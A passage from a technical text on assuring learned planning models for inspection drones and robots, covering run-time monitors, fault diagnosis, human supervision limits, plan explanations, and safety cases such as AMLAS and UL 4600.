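Run-time assurance slowed travel somewhat. One route took 10 seconds with the main controller alone, which could lead to collisions with obstacles; 14 seconds with run-time assurance; and 24 seconds with the fallback alone.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related method on a modified F-16 fighter. The software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as the level 180-degree turn used in these tests. As the safety margin shrinks, the software gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the manoeuvre. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed inside its geofence and altitude bounds. It exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the software limited the command and the aircraft responded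 with a delay.

### When the drone does not arrive

Suppose that eight minutes after take-off the monitor expects at(d1, tower), but the satellite position is 40 metres short. At least three things could have gone wrong:

| Possible fault | Example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The steel tower distorts satellite reception, and the drone has in fact arrived | A camera image or a second position sensor |
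| Motion | A worn motor gives too little thrust | The motor's log, or the same flight with another drone |
| Model | Fly lacks calm(to), and the drone cannot advance against the wind | A wind reading, or the same flight in calm air |

The geofence monitor does nothing, because the drone is inside the fence. If wind or anything else pushes the drone towards the fence, the fallback takes over. It keeps the drone inside the permitted area but does not account for the drone's goal of reaching the tower. In driving experiments, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise found that protecting the vehicle was not enough to keep its mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty.

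A mismatch alone is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose that in 10,000 flights, bad position readings cause four such mismatches, motors cause two and the model's missing precondition causes one. After one mismatch, the probabilities of these three causes are 57, 29 and 14 percent. If a camera confirms that the drone is short of the tower, and would wrongly do so in only one in 20 cases of a bad position reading, the probabilities become 6, 63 and 31 percent. If the wind is also high, which is always true when the missing precondition is the cause but only one time in ten otherwise, the probability of that cause rises to 82 percent.

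When the robot's observed state differs from the predicted one, some systems assume in advance whether the execution or the model is at fault. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) compares the state that a PDDL model predicts with the state the robot observes, and treats a difference as a sign of incorrect execution. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) assumes the model is wrong. When a simulated robot fails to take a potato from a closed fridge, the system prompts a language model to treat the robot's skills as correct and find the fault in the planning model. This is reasonable in a simulator with tested skills, but on a drone with a worn motor it could lead the language model to change an accurate description of the Fly action.

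Perception errors are a common cause of failure. In *UniDomain*, errors in locating or recognising objects accounted for 53 percent of the failures during planning, gaps in the action model for 33 percent and misread goals for 13 percent. Such counts depend on who assigns the causes. *Mind2Act World* (2026) sorts failed robot runs by their first unrecoverable error, but cautions that this classification does not test what caused the failure. It also has a separate category for runs that leave too little evidence to classify.

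### Choosing a response

The drone has to do something before anyone knows the cause. It can respond in several ways:

- Retry the action. This suits brief disturbances. When Sliwowski and Lee's robot arm failed to pick up a cloth, the monitor noticed and the arm succeeded on its second attempt. A drone that retries against a steady wind only drains its battery.
- Replan from the observed state. The drone is now 40 metres from the tower, which is not a site in its model. Fly requires the drone to be at some site, so the planner finds no plan until the software gives the drone's position a name.
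- Hover or land. The drone in *E2E-Fly* (2026) drops back to a stabilised hover when its software detects a hazard or a person orders it to. Hovering gives the operator time to investigate, as long as the battery lasts.
- Restrict the action. Until someone finds the cause, the operator can forbid flights to the tower or flights in similar weather.
- Revise the model. This takes longest and needs the most evidence about the cause.

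*Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives an example of revising a symbolic model. After a robot failed to grip an object, the researchers' system refined the PDDL description of gripping, whose preconditions involve the robot's distance and angle to the object. The next plan succeeded. This example shows that the method can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

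A robot can carry out an action badly even when the symbolic description of the action is correct. In *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models*, Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer (2021) give each action a separate learned model of its execution. The model for grasping a handle contains the spatial relations the grasp should satisfy and predicts the chance of success for a given hand position. The robot can use this model to diagnose and correct a failed grasp without changing the planner's action model.

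*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) studies revision on a larger scale, with numerical models instead of PDDL. The robot starts with a physics engine that lacks some effects, such as wind or setting glue. A language model, Claude Opus 5, writes code for the missing effects, and the system uses noisy observations to estimate quantities such as wind strength. After each skill, the system checks whether the expected outcome is more likely true than false. If it isn't, the language model can change the plan, run an experiment, update the estimates or rewrite the code.

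The system solved all 25 runs in five simulated domains, while three simpler approaches solved 14 to 16 each. A version of the system without explicit uncertainty estimates solved 21. It fell furthest behind the full system when mistakes were irreversible, solving three of five runs in a task where releasing too many balloons could burst one against the ceiling.

Liang and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot with an electric fan and two dominoes. After two gusts, the robot had learned enough about the wind and the dominoes' masses to plan a new task. It predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 centimetres, and the domino slid 9.9. This was one recorded run, and the researchers state that it does not establish general operational safety.

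### Why one counterexample is enough

An action model is safe only if its predictions are right in every state where it allows an action. If a drone's model allows a flight and predicts arrival, a single failure to arrive shows that the model is unsafe, even after 10,000 successful flights. The operator first has to confirm that the preconditions held at take-off, that the drone attempted the right flight and that it did not arrive. Whether wind or a worn motor caused the failure affects only the choice of repair, because the model predicted arrival in both cases.

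A claim about the failure rate can still hold after a failed mission. After 299 test missions without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.0 percent. If mission 300 fails, the bound rises to 1.6 percent.

If SAM learned the model, the failed flight also shows that an assumption of SAM's safety proof is false. Rerunning SAM with the failed flight added would return the same model, because SAM does not use failures. An engineer has to find the incorrect record, extend the vocabulary or add a precondition by hand.

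### Old evidence for a new model

Some safety evidence remains valid when a model changes. Adding a precondition can only remove plans, so if a model checker has proved that no plan takes a drone to an occupied site, this stays true of the restricted model. Removing a precondition or changing an effect can create new plans, so engineers have to repeat the proof.

Flight tests are harder to reuse, because even a new restriction in the model can make the planner choose different plans. For example, once Fly requires a calm destination, the planner may send drones on a longer, untested route, which the earlier success rate doesn't cover.

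After a repair, an operator can avoid some retesting by running the planner on the old test missions again. Suppose 280 of 299 missions produce exactly the same plan as before. If the aircraft and conditions have not changed, those results still apply, and the operator needs to fly only the other 19 missions. This works only if the operator did not use any of the 299 missions to design the repair, because a mission that prompted the repair is not an independent test of it.

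### When the environment drifts

A model that is right when the drone enters service can become wrong later. Suppose the company replaces its thermal cameras with ordinary ones that need daylight. SAM has learned from years of successful night inspections that Inspect does not require daylight, and no new recording can reverse this. The operator has to discard the inspection records from before the change and have SAM relearn the action.

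Gradual changes are harder to notice. If an alarm went off after three failures in a set of 50 flights, it would have only a 46 percent chance in each set of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 5 percent. If the rate stayed at 1 percent, the chance of a false alarm would be 1.4 percent per set. Measurements such as the battery charge left on arrival can give an earlier warning, because they may worsen for months before a flight fails.

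Programs that adapt quickly have their own weaknesses. The symbolic model in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) can change after a single observation. This is useful if the environment has changed, but one false reading from a noisy sensor could make a correct model wrong. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) describes a system that adapts only when a change stops its plan from working. If a battery lost a little capacity every month, the system would not react until a mission failed.

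### What monitors miss

A monitor can check only what the sensors report. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a real robot looking for a chicken burger picked up a fish burger. Its software checked the type of burger but misclassified it as chicken, and the robot carried on.

Fixed limits can also fail when sensor readings are wrong. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports tests in which researchers fed false sensor readings to a real quadrotor. An ordinary safety filter let it enter a forbidden region in two of these attacks. A version that also used a second, independent set of sensors brought the drone back to safety. Both sets included satellite positioning, so jamming might have affected both.

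Monitors may also react too late. Sliwowski and Lee's system suspends its checks during the main part of an action, when the correct state is ambiguous. When someone pulled the robot's arm and caused a spill, the system raised the alarm only after the pouring phase. To limit false alarms, it also waits until it has detected a failure in eight consecutive images. At 30 images a second, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 2.7 metres in that time.

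Even fast software needs a margin for delay. In four real flights with the safety filter from *FastBridge* (2026), a quadrotor came within 17 centimetres of an obstacle. Some commands were 153 milliseconds old. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 77 centimetres in that time.

Predicting a problem leaves more time to respond to it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a system that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre breaks a safety limit. The researchers calibrated its warnings on simulated flights, so the error rates apply to real flights only if the simulation is realistic. *GURU* notes that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

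The fallback must itself be safe. Landing is a sensible response to a low battery over an empty field but not over a crowd. According to *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024), European risk guidance places small drones in ground risk class 1 over a controlled area. Over a gathering of people, the class rises to 7 if the pilot can see the drone and 8 if not.

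Some systems choose a landing site during the emergency. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a camera to give every visible patch of ground a risk score, low for grass and high for people and vehicles. The system keeps the highest score it has given each patch, so a road is still rated dangerous after a car has passed. More than 90 percent of the landings succeeded, but the researchers moved a simulated drone through recorded videos of real streets and did not land an aircraft among people.

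*Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to decide where a drone should land. Other software finds flat surfaces, and the model ranks up to five of them. The model then checks the chosen surface again from close up, which can reveal a pedestrian who has walked into the landing area. The ranking prompt requires the model to choose a surface every time, so if all the surfaces are dangerous, only the second check can prevent a bad landing.

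Choosing the least dangerous spot does not help if every spot within reach is dangerous. The rule that Singletary and colleagues use for the F-16 suggests instead entering a place only if the backup manoeuvre can still end safely from there. For a drone with a failing battery, this means staying within reach of an empty landing site throughout the route. After a sudden loss of thrust, the drone may be unable to reach any site, and only a parachute or a route that avoids the crowd would protect the people below.

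## What human supervisors can and cannot check

Execution monitors respond only to conditions that engineers have programmed into them, so operators also rely on people to notice other problems. For the inspection drone, human oversight involves four separate tasks:

| Task | What the person works from | Time available | Errors they can catch | Errors they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
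| Choosing the vocabulary and training data | Lists of hazards and sensors, flight logs | Days or weeks | A missing predicate, weather in which no pilot flew | Hazards that nobody consulted knows about |
| Reviewing the learned model | Preconditions and effects | Hours | Absurd preconditions, impossible effects | Missing preconditions |
| Approving a plan | The goal, the actions, a map | Minutes | A wrong goal, a route over people | Conditions that the map does not show |
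| Intervening during execution | Positions, video, alarms | Seconds | Visible departures from the plan | Trouble with a drone they are not watching |

The best time for engineers to add wind to the model is while they are choosing its vocabulary, when they can still ask pilots what the pilots avoid. Engineers can also look for gaps in the training data by comparing the dates of recorded flights with weather records. This comparison might show that no pilot flew in winds above eight metres per second.

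A person who approves plans can notice when the formal goal is not what the user meant, which no validator can do. Quartey separates this check from checking that a plan satisfies the goal. Suppose a client wants the tower inspected before the site opens, but the goal is only inspected(tower). A plan to inspect it at noon, after the site has opened, passes validation, and only someone who knows about the client's request can see the problem.

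### Can people read a learned model?

Researchers often argue that symbolic models are easier to oversee than neural networks because people can read them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim about rules in temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people.

Suppose a learning program returns this version of Fly:

```
(:action fly
  :parameters (?d - drone ?from ?to - site)
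  :precondition (and (at ?d ?from) (charged ?d)
                     (not (inspected ?to)))
  :effect (and (at ?d ?to) (not (at ?d ?from))))
```

The learned action model has two errors. It prevents a drone from flying to a site it has already inspected, which anyone who knows the work will probably question. It also omits the condition calm(to), which a reader will notice only if they think of wind unprompted. The first error is easier to spot but less dangerous, since it only blocks missions.

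Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments*, found the same difficulty when 11 people taught a Baxter robot to move a block between two zones. The resulting preconditions covered only red blocks and did not require the destination to be empty. The participants reviewed these preconditions, but when the researchers asked for improvements, nobody pointed out either fault until after watching the robot fail, when all 11 did. Almost half had assumed the robot would account for the occupied zone, although its model did not include that condition.

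Most participants also struggled to put the missing precondition into words, so the researchers recommend that the software offer a list of possible conditions. For the drone, a reviewer would answer 11 questions, including "Does flying depend on whether the destination is calm?" The reviewer would be much less likely to overlook the missing precondition, but only if the vocabulary includes calm(site).

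People also find it hard to judge what a set of rules permits. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag, allowed it to lose, or could not be satisfied by any plan. On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time. Always answering that the rules guaranteed a win would have scored about 50 percent, because half the rule sets did.

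When the rules allowed a loss, participants were wrong more often than right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help. Its 55 participants chose between only two answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Participants who only read the rules scored 62 percent. Those who also drew example paths scored 66 percent, or 67 percent when software checked that their paths obeyed the rules. These differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent.

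Finding three safe paths does not show that every permitted path is safe. One participant took a better approach, looking for unsafe paths by imagining that the robot was trying to lose. A model checker searches for unsafe paths automatically, so a reviewer's time may be better spent judging the counterexamples it finds than searching for them.

The experience of graduate students in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that PDDL has similar problems, although a short list of preconditions is easier to read than the temporal logic and abstract games used in these two experiments. When the students asked an AI agent to write a robot domain, the code passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions. They produced more complete files by writing the PDDL themselves and using the agent to check the grammar, though this still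 took several attempts.

Reviewing plans can reveal errors that people miss when they read the model. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a system that lets users read the model and review its plans. A user can also suggest a plan, and if the model rejects it, the software shows which precondition was not met. Suggesting a flight back to an inspected home site would expose the unnecessary precondition in Fly. To expose the missing precondition, the user would have to suggest a flight into wind and notice that the model wrongly accepts it.

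### Explaining a plan by correcting the person's model

A person may reject a good plan because they misunderstand how the robot works. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose that the software explain a plan by correcting the person's model where it differs from the robot's.

Let π be the robot's plan, M_R the robot's model and M_H the person's model. Each possible edit changes one precondition, effect, cost, goal or starting fact in M_H to match M_R. A complete explanation is a set of edits that produces a new model M′ in which

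cost(π, M′) = the cost of the cheapest plan in M′.

The software searches for the smallest such set, so that the person has as little as possible to take in.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, it plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. A person who does not know about either requirement expects the robot to skip the tuck. The explanation makes a single edit to the person's model, adding that moving requires a tucked arm. The shortest plan in the corrected model has the same four actions as the robot's.

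The explanation leaves out two other differences between the models, which are that moving also requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If the person later learned only that the torso must be down, the plan would look wrong again, because in their model tucking the arm does not lower it. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that stays complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

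The method assumes that the software knows the person's model and that the person can find the best plan in it. There may also be several equally short explanations. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of these more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

In a second paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a simulated search-and-rescue task. In the first study, 22 people explained a robot's routes to a teammate with an outdated map. They mostly corrected every difference between that map and the robot's, unless they were told to use as little information as possible, in which case they mostly gave the smallest complete explanation.

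In the second study, 27 people with outdated maps judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation were mostly right, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The researchers warned of a large penalty for accepting an impossible route, but every route they showed was possible and every explanation came from a correct map. The study therefore provides no evidence that explanations help people catch a faulty plan.

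An explanation can mislead because every edit moves the person's model towards the robot's, even when the person was right. Suppose the drone plans to take the short route through the gap in the ridge, and the operator knows that the gap is windy and that drones need calm air. If the learned model omits the precondition calm(to), the explanation will be "Flying does not require a calm destination." An experienced operator would recognise this as false and could correct the drone's model, while a new employee might accept it.

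An error about current conditions is harder to challenge. If the model of Fly is correct but a faulty anemometer reports calm air, the explanation will be "The gap is calm." This is clear and plausible, and a remote operator has no way to know that it is false. If the operator's model and the drone's model both omit wind, the software has no difference to explain.

Operators can also question a plan by adding constraints, as *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes. An operator might ask why the drone does not go around the ridge. The planner would then find a route around it and compare that with the original plan, showing the operator that the detour takes four flights instead of two. But the comparison uses the drone's model, so if that model omits wind, the shorter route will look better even if wind makes it the worse choice.

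Alternatively, the drone could follow a plan that already makes sense to the operator. In the 2018 study, such plans had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's preferred plans. Following such a plan can add some safety. The route round the ridge works in both the drone's model and the operator's, so it fails only if both models are wrong about it.

### How many drones one person can supervise

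As *GURU* notes, US rules for small drones still limit a pilot to one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Operators want to raise that number, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a way to estimate how far they can. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to give it new instructions or solve its problem. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is then

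fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise up to 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones, a number called the fan-out. The operator helps each drone in turn and returns to the first 150 seconds after starting to help it, just as its 120 seconds alone end.

This schedule leaves the operator no time to rest or catch up. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. This operator would be busy 60 percent of the time with three drones and 80 percent with four, so the limit by that standard is three.

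The formula also leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for the operator to notice a problem or finish helping another drone. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. With an average wait of 30 seconds, the example becomes 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

Simultaneous alarms make the waits much longer. If a gust front reaches all five drones at once and each needs 30 seconds of help, the last one waits two minutes before the operator gets to it. Drones in the same fleet are especially likely to fail together, because they fly in the same weather and may share an action model that omits calm(to).

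Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with three people at each of four levels of automation. In the harder sessions, accounting for the time drones spent waiting lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. People's failure to notice a problem caused 63 percent of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

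How long operators think they can leave a drone alone also matters. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate this estimate from the time the robot can actually manage alone. They found that the two most common fan-out models both predict too many robots. If the operator in the example checks each drone after 60 seconds when it could manage 120, the simple formula gives three drones instead of five. If the operator instead leaves a drone alone for longer than it can manage, they will find its problems late.

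More automation can considerably raise the number of drones one person can supervise. For *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), Adams, Sanchez and colleagues worked with the drone-delivery company Wing to test pilots in one-hour simulations. The pilots' workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between supervising 25 to 30 drones in flight and supervising 80 to 100. The researchers conclude that the results debunk the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

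This conclusion is too strong for a study with six pilots, because such a small sample could easily miss a real difference. The tasks also help explain the result. Wing's drones handle many unexpected events themselves, and when the weather turned bad, the pilot was supposed to pause the whole operation, which is one decision however many drones are flying. If each drone had needed its own diagnosis, the number of drones would probably have mattered more.

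Other features of the work may affect a supervisor's workload as much as the number of drones does. Commercial UAV News reports that research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 identified communication demands as the main cause of workload.

Sudden changes in fleet size can also affect supervision. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms and asked for the colour of the drone that had vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it and removing eight raised it. Software can detect a missing drone more reliably than a person can, so the experiment measures people's attention rather than their performance at a job they should be given.

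### Complacency and delay

A supervisor who sees a system work nearly every time may become complacent and stop watching closely. They may also show automation bias, accepting a computer's recommendation too readily even when other evidence contradicts it. If one plan in a thousand is dangerous and a supervisor reviews 20 a day, they will see a dangerous plan about once every 50 working days, after approving roughly a thousand safe ones.

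An operator can measure how often a supervisor misses faulty plans by adding some to the queue and stopping any that the supervisor approves. If the supervisor rejects all of 29 such plans, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is just under 10 percent. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so a supervisor who catches every route over people might still miss a flight into wind.

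Helpful software can also distract supervisors from more urgent problems. At one level of automation in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the software highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

At the highest level of automation, the software armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Predicted fan-out still fell by 36 percent once the researchers included waiting time, because participants continued to miss other problems. A system that relies on a veto also goes ahead when the supervisor isn't paying attention. If a drone instead has to wait for approval before it enters the gap, an inattentive supervisor causes a delay rather than a crash.

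Even an attentive supervisor needs time to notice a problem, diagnose it, choose a response and send the command. In the same experiment, participants took an average of 82 seconds from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution. The simulation ran several times faster than real time and the tasks were military, so the figure does not transfer directly to inspection work. But a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 820 metres in that time. If it is 300 metres from the gap, the supervisor has only 30 seconds. An automatic fallback therefore has to protect against immediate danger, which leaves people free to deal with problems that develop slowly.

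### Reviewing the Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned by Claude, a vision-language model from Anthropic, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so the engineers reviewing the plans could not intervene after sending the commands and had to find any errors beforehand.

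Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, then wrote waypoints as commands for the rover. It did not use a learned symbolic action model, so the engineers had only the route to review, with no preconditions or effects. They ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.

The engineers also had ground-level images that Claude lacked. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that these gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor. They divided the route there into finer steps and otherwise made only minor changes. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009.

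Both drives succeeded, but with only two trials the failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The case is therefore better evidence for how to organise a review than for how reliable the planning was. The engineers could improve the route because they had seen the ground from another angle. A drone operator could likewise give the person who approves plans information that the planner did not use, such as a wind forecast and a live camera view of the tower.

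## Safety cases and regulation for robots and drones

The drone's operator may have a proof about the learned model, a record of test flights, a validated plan, several monitors and a person who approves routes. A safety case connects this evidence in a single argument. It states a claim about a machine in a particular use, divides the claim into premises and gives evidence for each. *ACCESS* (2024), which includes a case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, ties the claim to a defined operational context, so a case for inspecting quarries does not cover city streets.

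Other industries have used safety cases for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration requests them from makers of infusion pumps, and international standards recommend them for road vehicles and railway electronics, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). A NASA report quoted in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls them the most suitable way to organise the evidence for increasingly autonomous systems.

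### The argument for the inspection drone

Suppose the operator claims that the drone can inspect 20 industrial sites by day, in winds of up to eight metres per second, with an acceptably low risk of injuring anyone. The operator has to put a number on "acceptably low" before collecting the evidence. The argument has five premises:

1. The vocabulary covers the hazards.
2. The learned model is safe within stated conditions.
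3. The perceived starting state is correct.
4. The plan is valid and meets its safety constraints.
5. Execution follows the model, or a monitor or person steps in.

If the first four premises hold and the hardware works, the drone passes through the states the planner predicted, and none of those states violates a constraint. The fifth premise covers hardware faults and mistakes in the first four.

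Evidence about the vocabulary has to come from outside the training data, such as from pilots, incident reports and the aircraft's manual. For each hazard found in these sources, the operator can record which predicate backed by a sensor, safety constraint or limit on use deals with it. If the drone has no ice sensor, the operator might forbid flights below 5 °C. But nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Keeping the drone within the temperatures, winds and payloads of the recorded flights gives some protection against unlisted hazards, but not against those that depend on something nobody measured, such as radio interference at one site. The safety case therefore has to assume that no unlisted condition within its limits changes what an action does or whom it could hurt.

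The operator can support the learned model by citing SAM's safety proof and the flight records the model was learned from. A short separate program can confirm that SAM ran correctly by checking that each action's learned preconditions are exactly the literals that held before every recorded execution of that action. A model written by a language model has no such proof, so its safety case depends on tests.

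The proof assumes that every reading is correct, which is its weak point. The operator could change the program to delete a precondition only after several flights contradict it. With one false wind reading per thousand successful flights, requiring two contradicting flights instead of one lowers the chance of wrongly deleting calm(to) within 544 flights from 42 to 10 percent. Requiring three lowers it to 2 percent but blocks more missions. These figures assume independent errors, but a badly placed anemometer will repeat the same error every time the wind blows from a certain direction. The safety case also assumes that the logs label actions correctly, that actions have consistent results, and that later aircraft behave like the recorded ones.

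The tower mission depends on four facts at take-off: the drone's position, its charge, and calm air at home and at the tower. If the software gets each fact right 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, about one mission in 250 starts with at least one fact wrong. No proof about the action model reduces that figure. Calibration records and a second sensor of a different type help show that the facts were right when measured, but the wind may rise during an eight-minute flight. Each fact must either stay true until the drone needs it or be checked again on the way.

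The fourth premise has the strongest evidence. A formally verified validator can check every plan before take-off, and other software can check the flight path between the symbolic states. Both check only the rules that someone wrote. If the engineer forbade flights over occupied sites but forgot the public footpath between two of them, a plan that crossed the footpath would pass every check. The engineer still has to assume that the model is accurate, that the constraints cover the harms that matter, and that the formal goal is what the client wanted.

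Engineers can support the fifth premise by deliberately freezing a sensor, cutting the data link or overloading the onboard computer, then measuring whether the fallback starts in time. They can also plant faulty plans to see whether the reviewer rejects them. Such tests cover only the faults that engineers choose to cause. A person may also need more time to respond than the drone has left. The operator still assumes that a safe fallback, such as an empty landing site, is within reach whenever the drone needs one.

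A team that writes a safety case usually wants to use the machine, so it may overlook evidence that the machine is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this confirmation bias among researchers' criticisms of such cases, along with weak guidance on building arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty. One remedy is to hire someone to attack the case by describing a situation in which all the evidence is true and the drone still hurts somebody. If the flight logs cover only calm days, for example, that person could start with a flight in strong wind.

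### Failures that several layers share

The failure probabilities of the layers of protection can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, which should not be assumed. Suppose the planner sends a drone into dangerous wind on one mission in 1,000. In tests with a working anemometer, the monitor misses dangerous wind one time in 100, and the person who approves plans misses it one time in ten. Assuming independence, the monitor and the approver would both miss a dangerous flight on one mission in a million.

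For any two failures A and B, the correct rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is right only if a failure in one layer does not make failure in the next more likely. If a stuck anemometer causes half of the planner's errors, and the monitor and the reviewer's screen both use that anemometer, all three layers fail together on about one mission in 2,000. That is 500 times the rate given by multiplication. An operator with no evidence about how the failures are related can justify only the planner's own rate of one in 1,000, as if the monitor and the reviewer did nothing.

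Several gaps run through the drone's layers in this way:

| Shared gap | Layers that it can defeat together | More independent protection |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary omits wind | Learned model, plan validation, symbolic monitor, explanations to the reviewer | Limits on tilt and motor load; a weather forecast |
| The anemometer reads low | Training data, starting state, wind monitor, reviewer's screen | A second instrument, or wind estimated from the drone's drift |
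| Satellite positions are wrong | Starting state, arrival check, geofence | Camera-based positioning |
| One language model writes and reviews the action model | Preconditions, review of the plan | An engineer working from the aircraft's manual |
| A gust front reaches the whole fleet | Execution, the supervisor's attention | An automatic landing that needs no instructions |

The entries in the last column can also fail from the same cause. For instance, camera positioning and a human watching the video feed both fail in fog. The operator can test for shared causes by creating a fault in one layer and checking whether the next still works. For example, engineers can freeze the anemometer reading at two metres per second and turn on the fans in a test hall to find out whether the wind monitor has any other source of information.

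### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Researchers at the University of York have published guidance for two parts of this argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages that run alongside development, from setting safety requirements through data, learning and verification to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

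Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole machine. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage method that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. Engineers repeat the stages as they learn more. SACE applies to environments that are complex but known. For the drone, that is close to assuming the premise about the vocabulary, so a team using SACE would still have to find out about the wind.

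UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete product and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists topics the case must address but sets no pass mark for a learned component. It also calls for measurements during operation that show whether the claims still hold. For the drone, the operator could track how often Fly ends somewhere other than its predicted destination and how often two anemometers disagree. Tracking either might reveal a false premise before anyone is hurt.

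Methods written for neural networks don't fit learned symbolic models well. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS assumes offline supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples before deployment, and always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. This approach suits the software that decides from a camera image whether an inspection succeeded, but it suits the action model less well because average accuracy is a poor guide to the routes a planner will choose.

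Assurance methods for conventional software start from written requirements, trace each line of code to one, and test the code against them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this does not work for neural networks: engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, and a single test can exercise every neuron. Engineers can read a symbolic model line by line, and a model checker can search the states it allows. But no requirement explains why SAM's version of Fly includes calm(to), which is there because the air was calm before every recorded flight.

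The model therefore needs both kinds of evidence. Engineers can check the flight logs as they would a neural network's training data, looking at the sensors, the labels and the range of weather covered. They can then verify the finished PDDL file against the safety constraints, as they would other software. Verification does not correct errors in the logs, and the planner could still fly the drone over the yard even if the logs are good.

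### Aviation rules in December 2026

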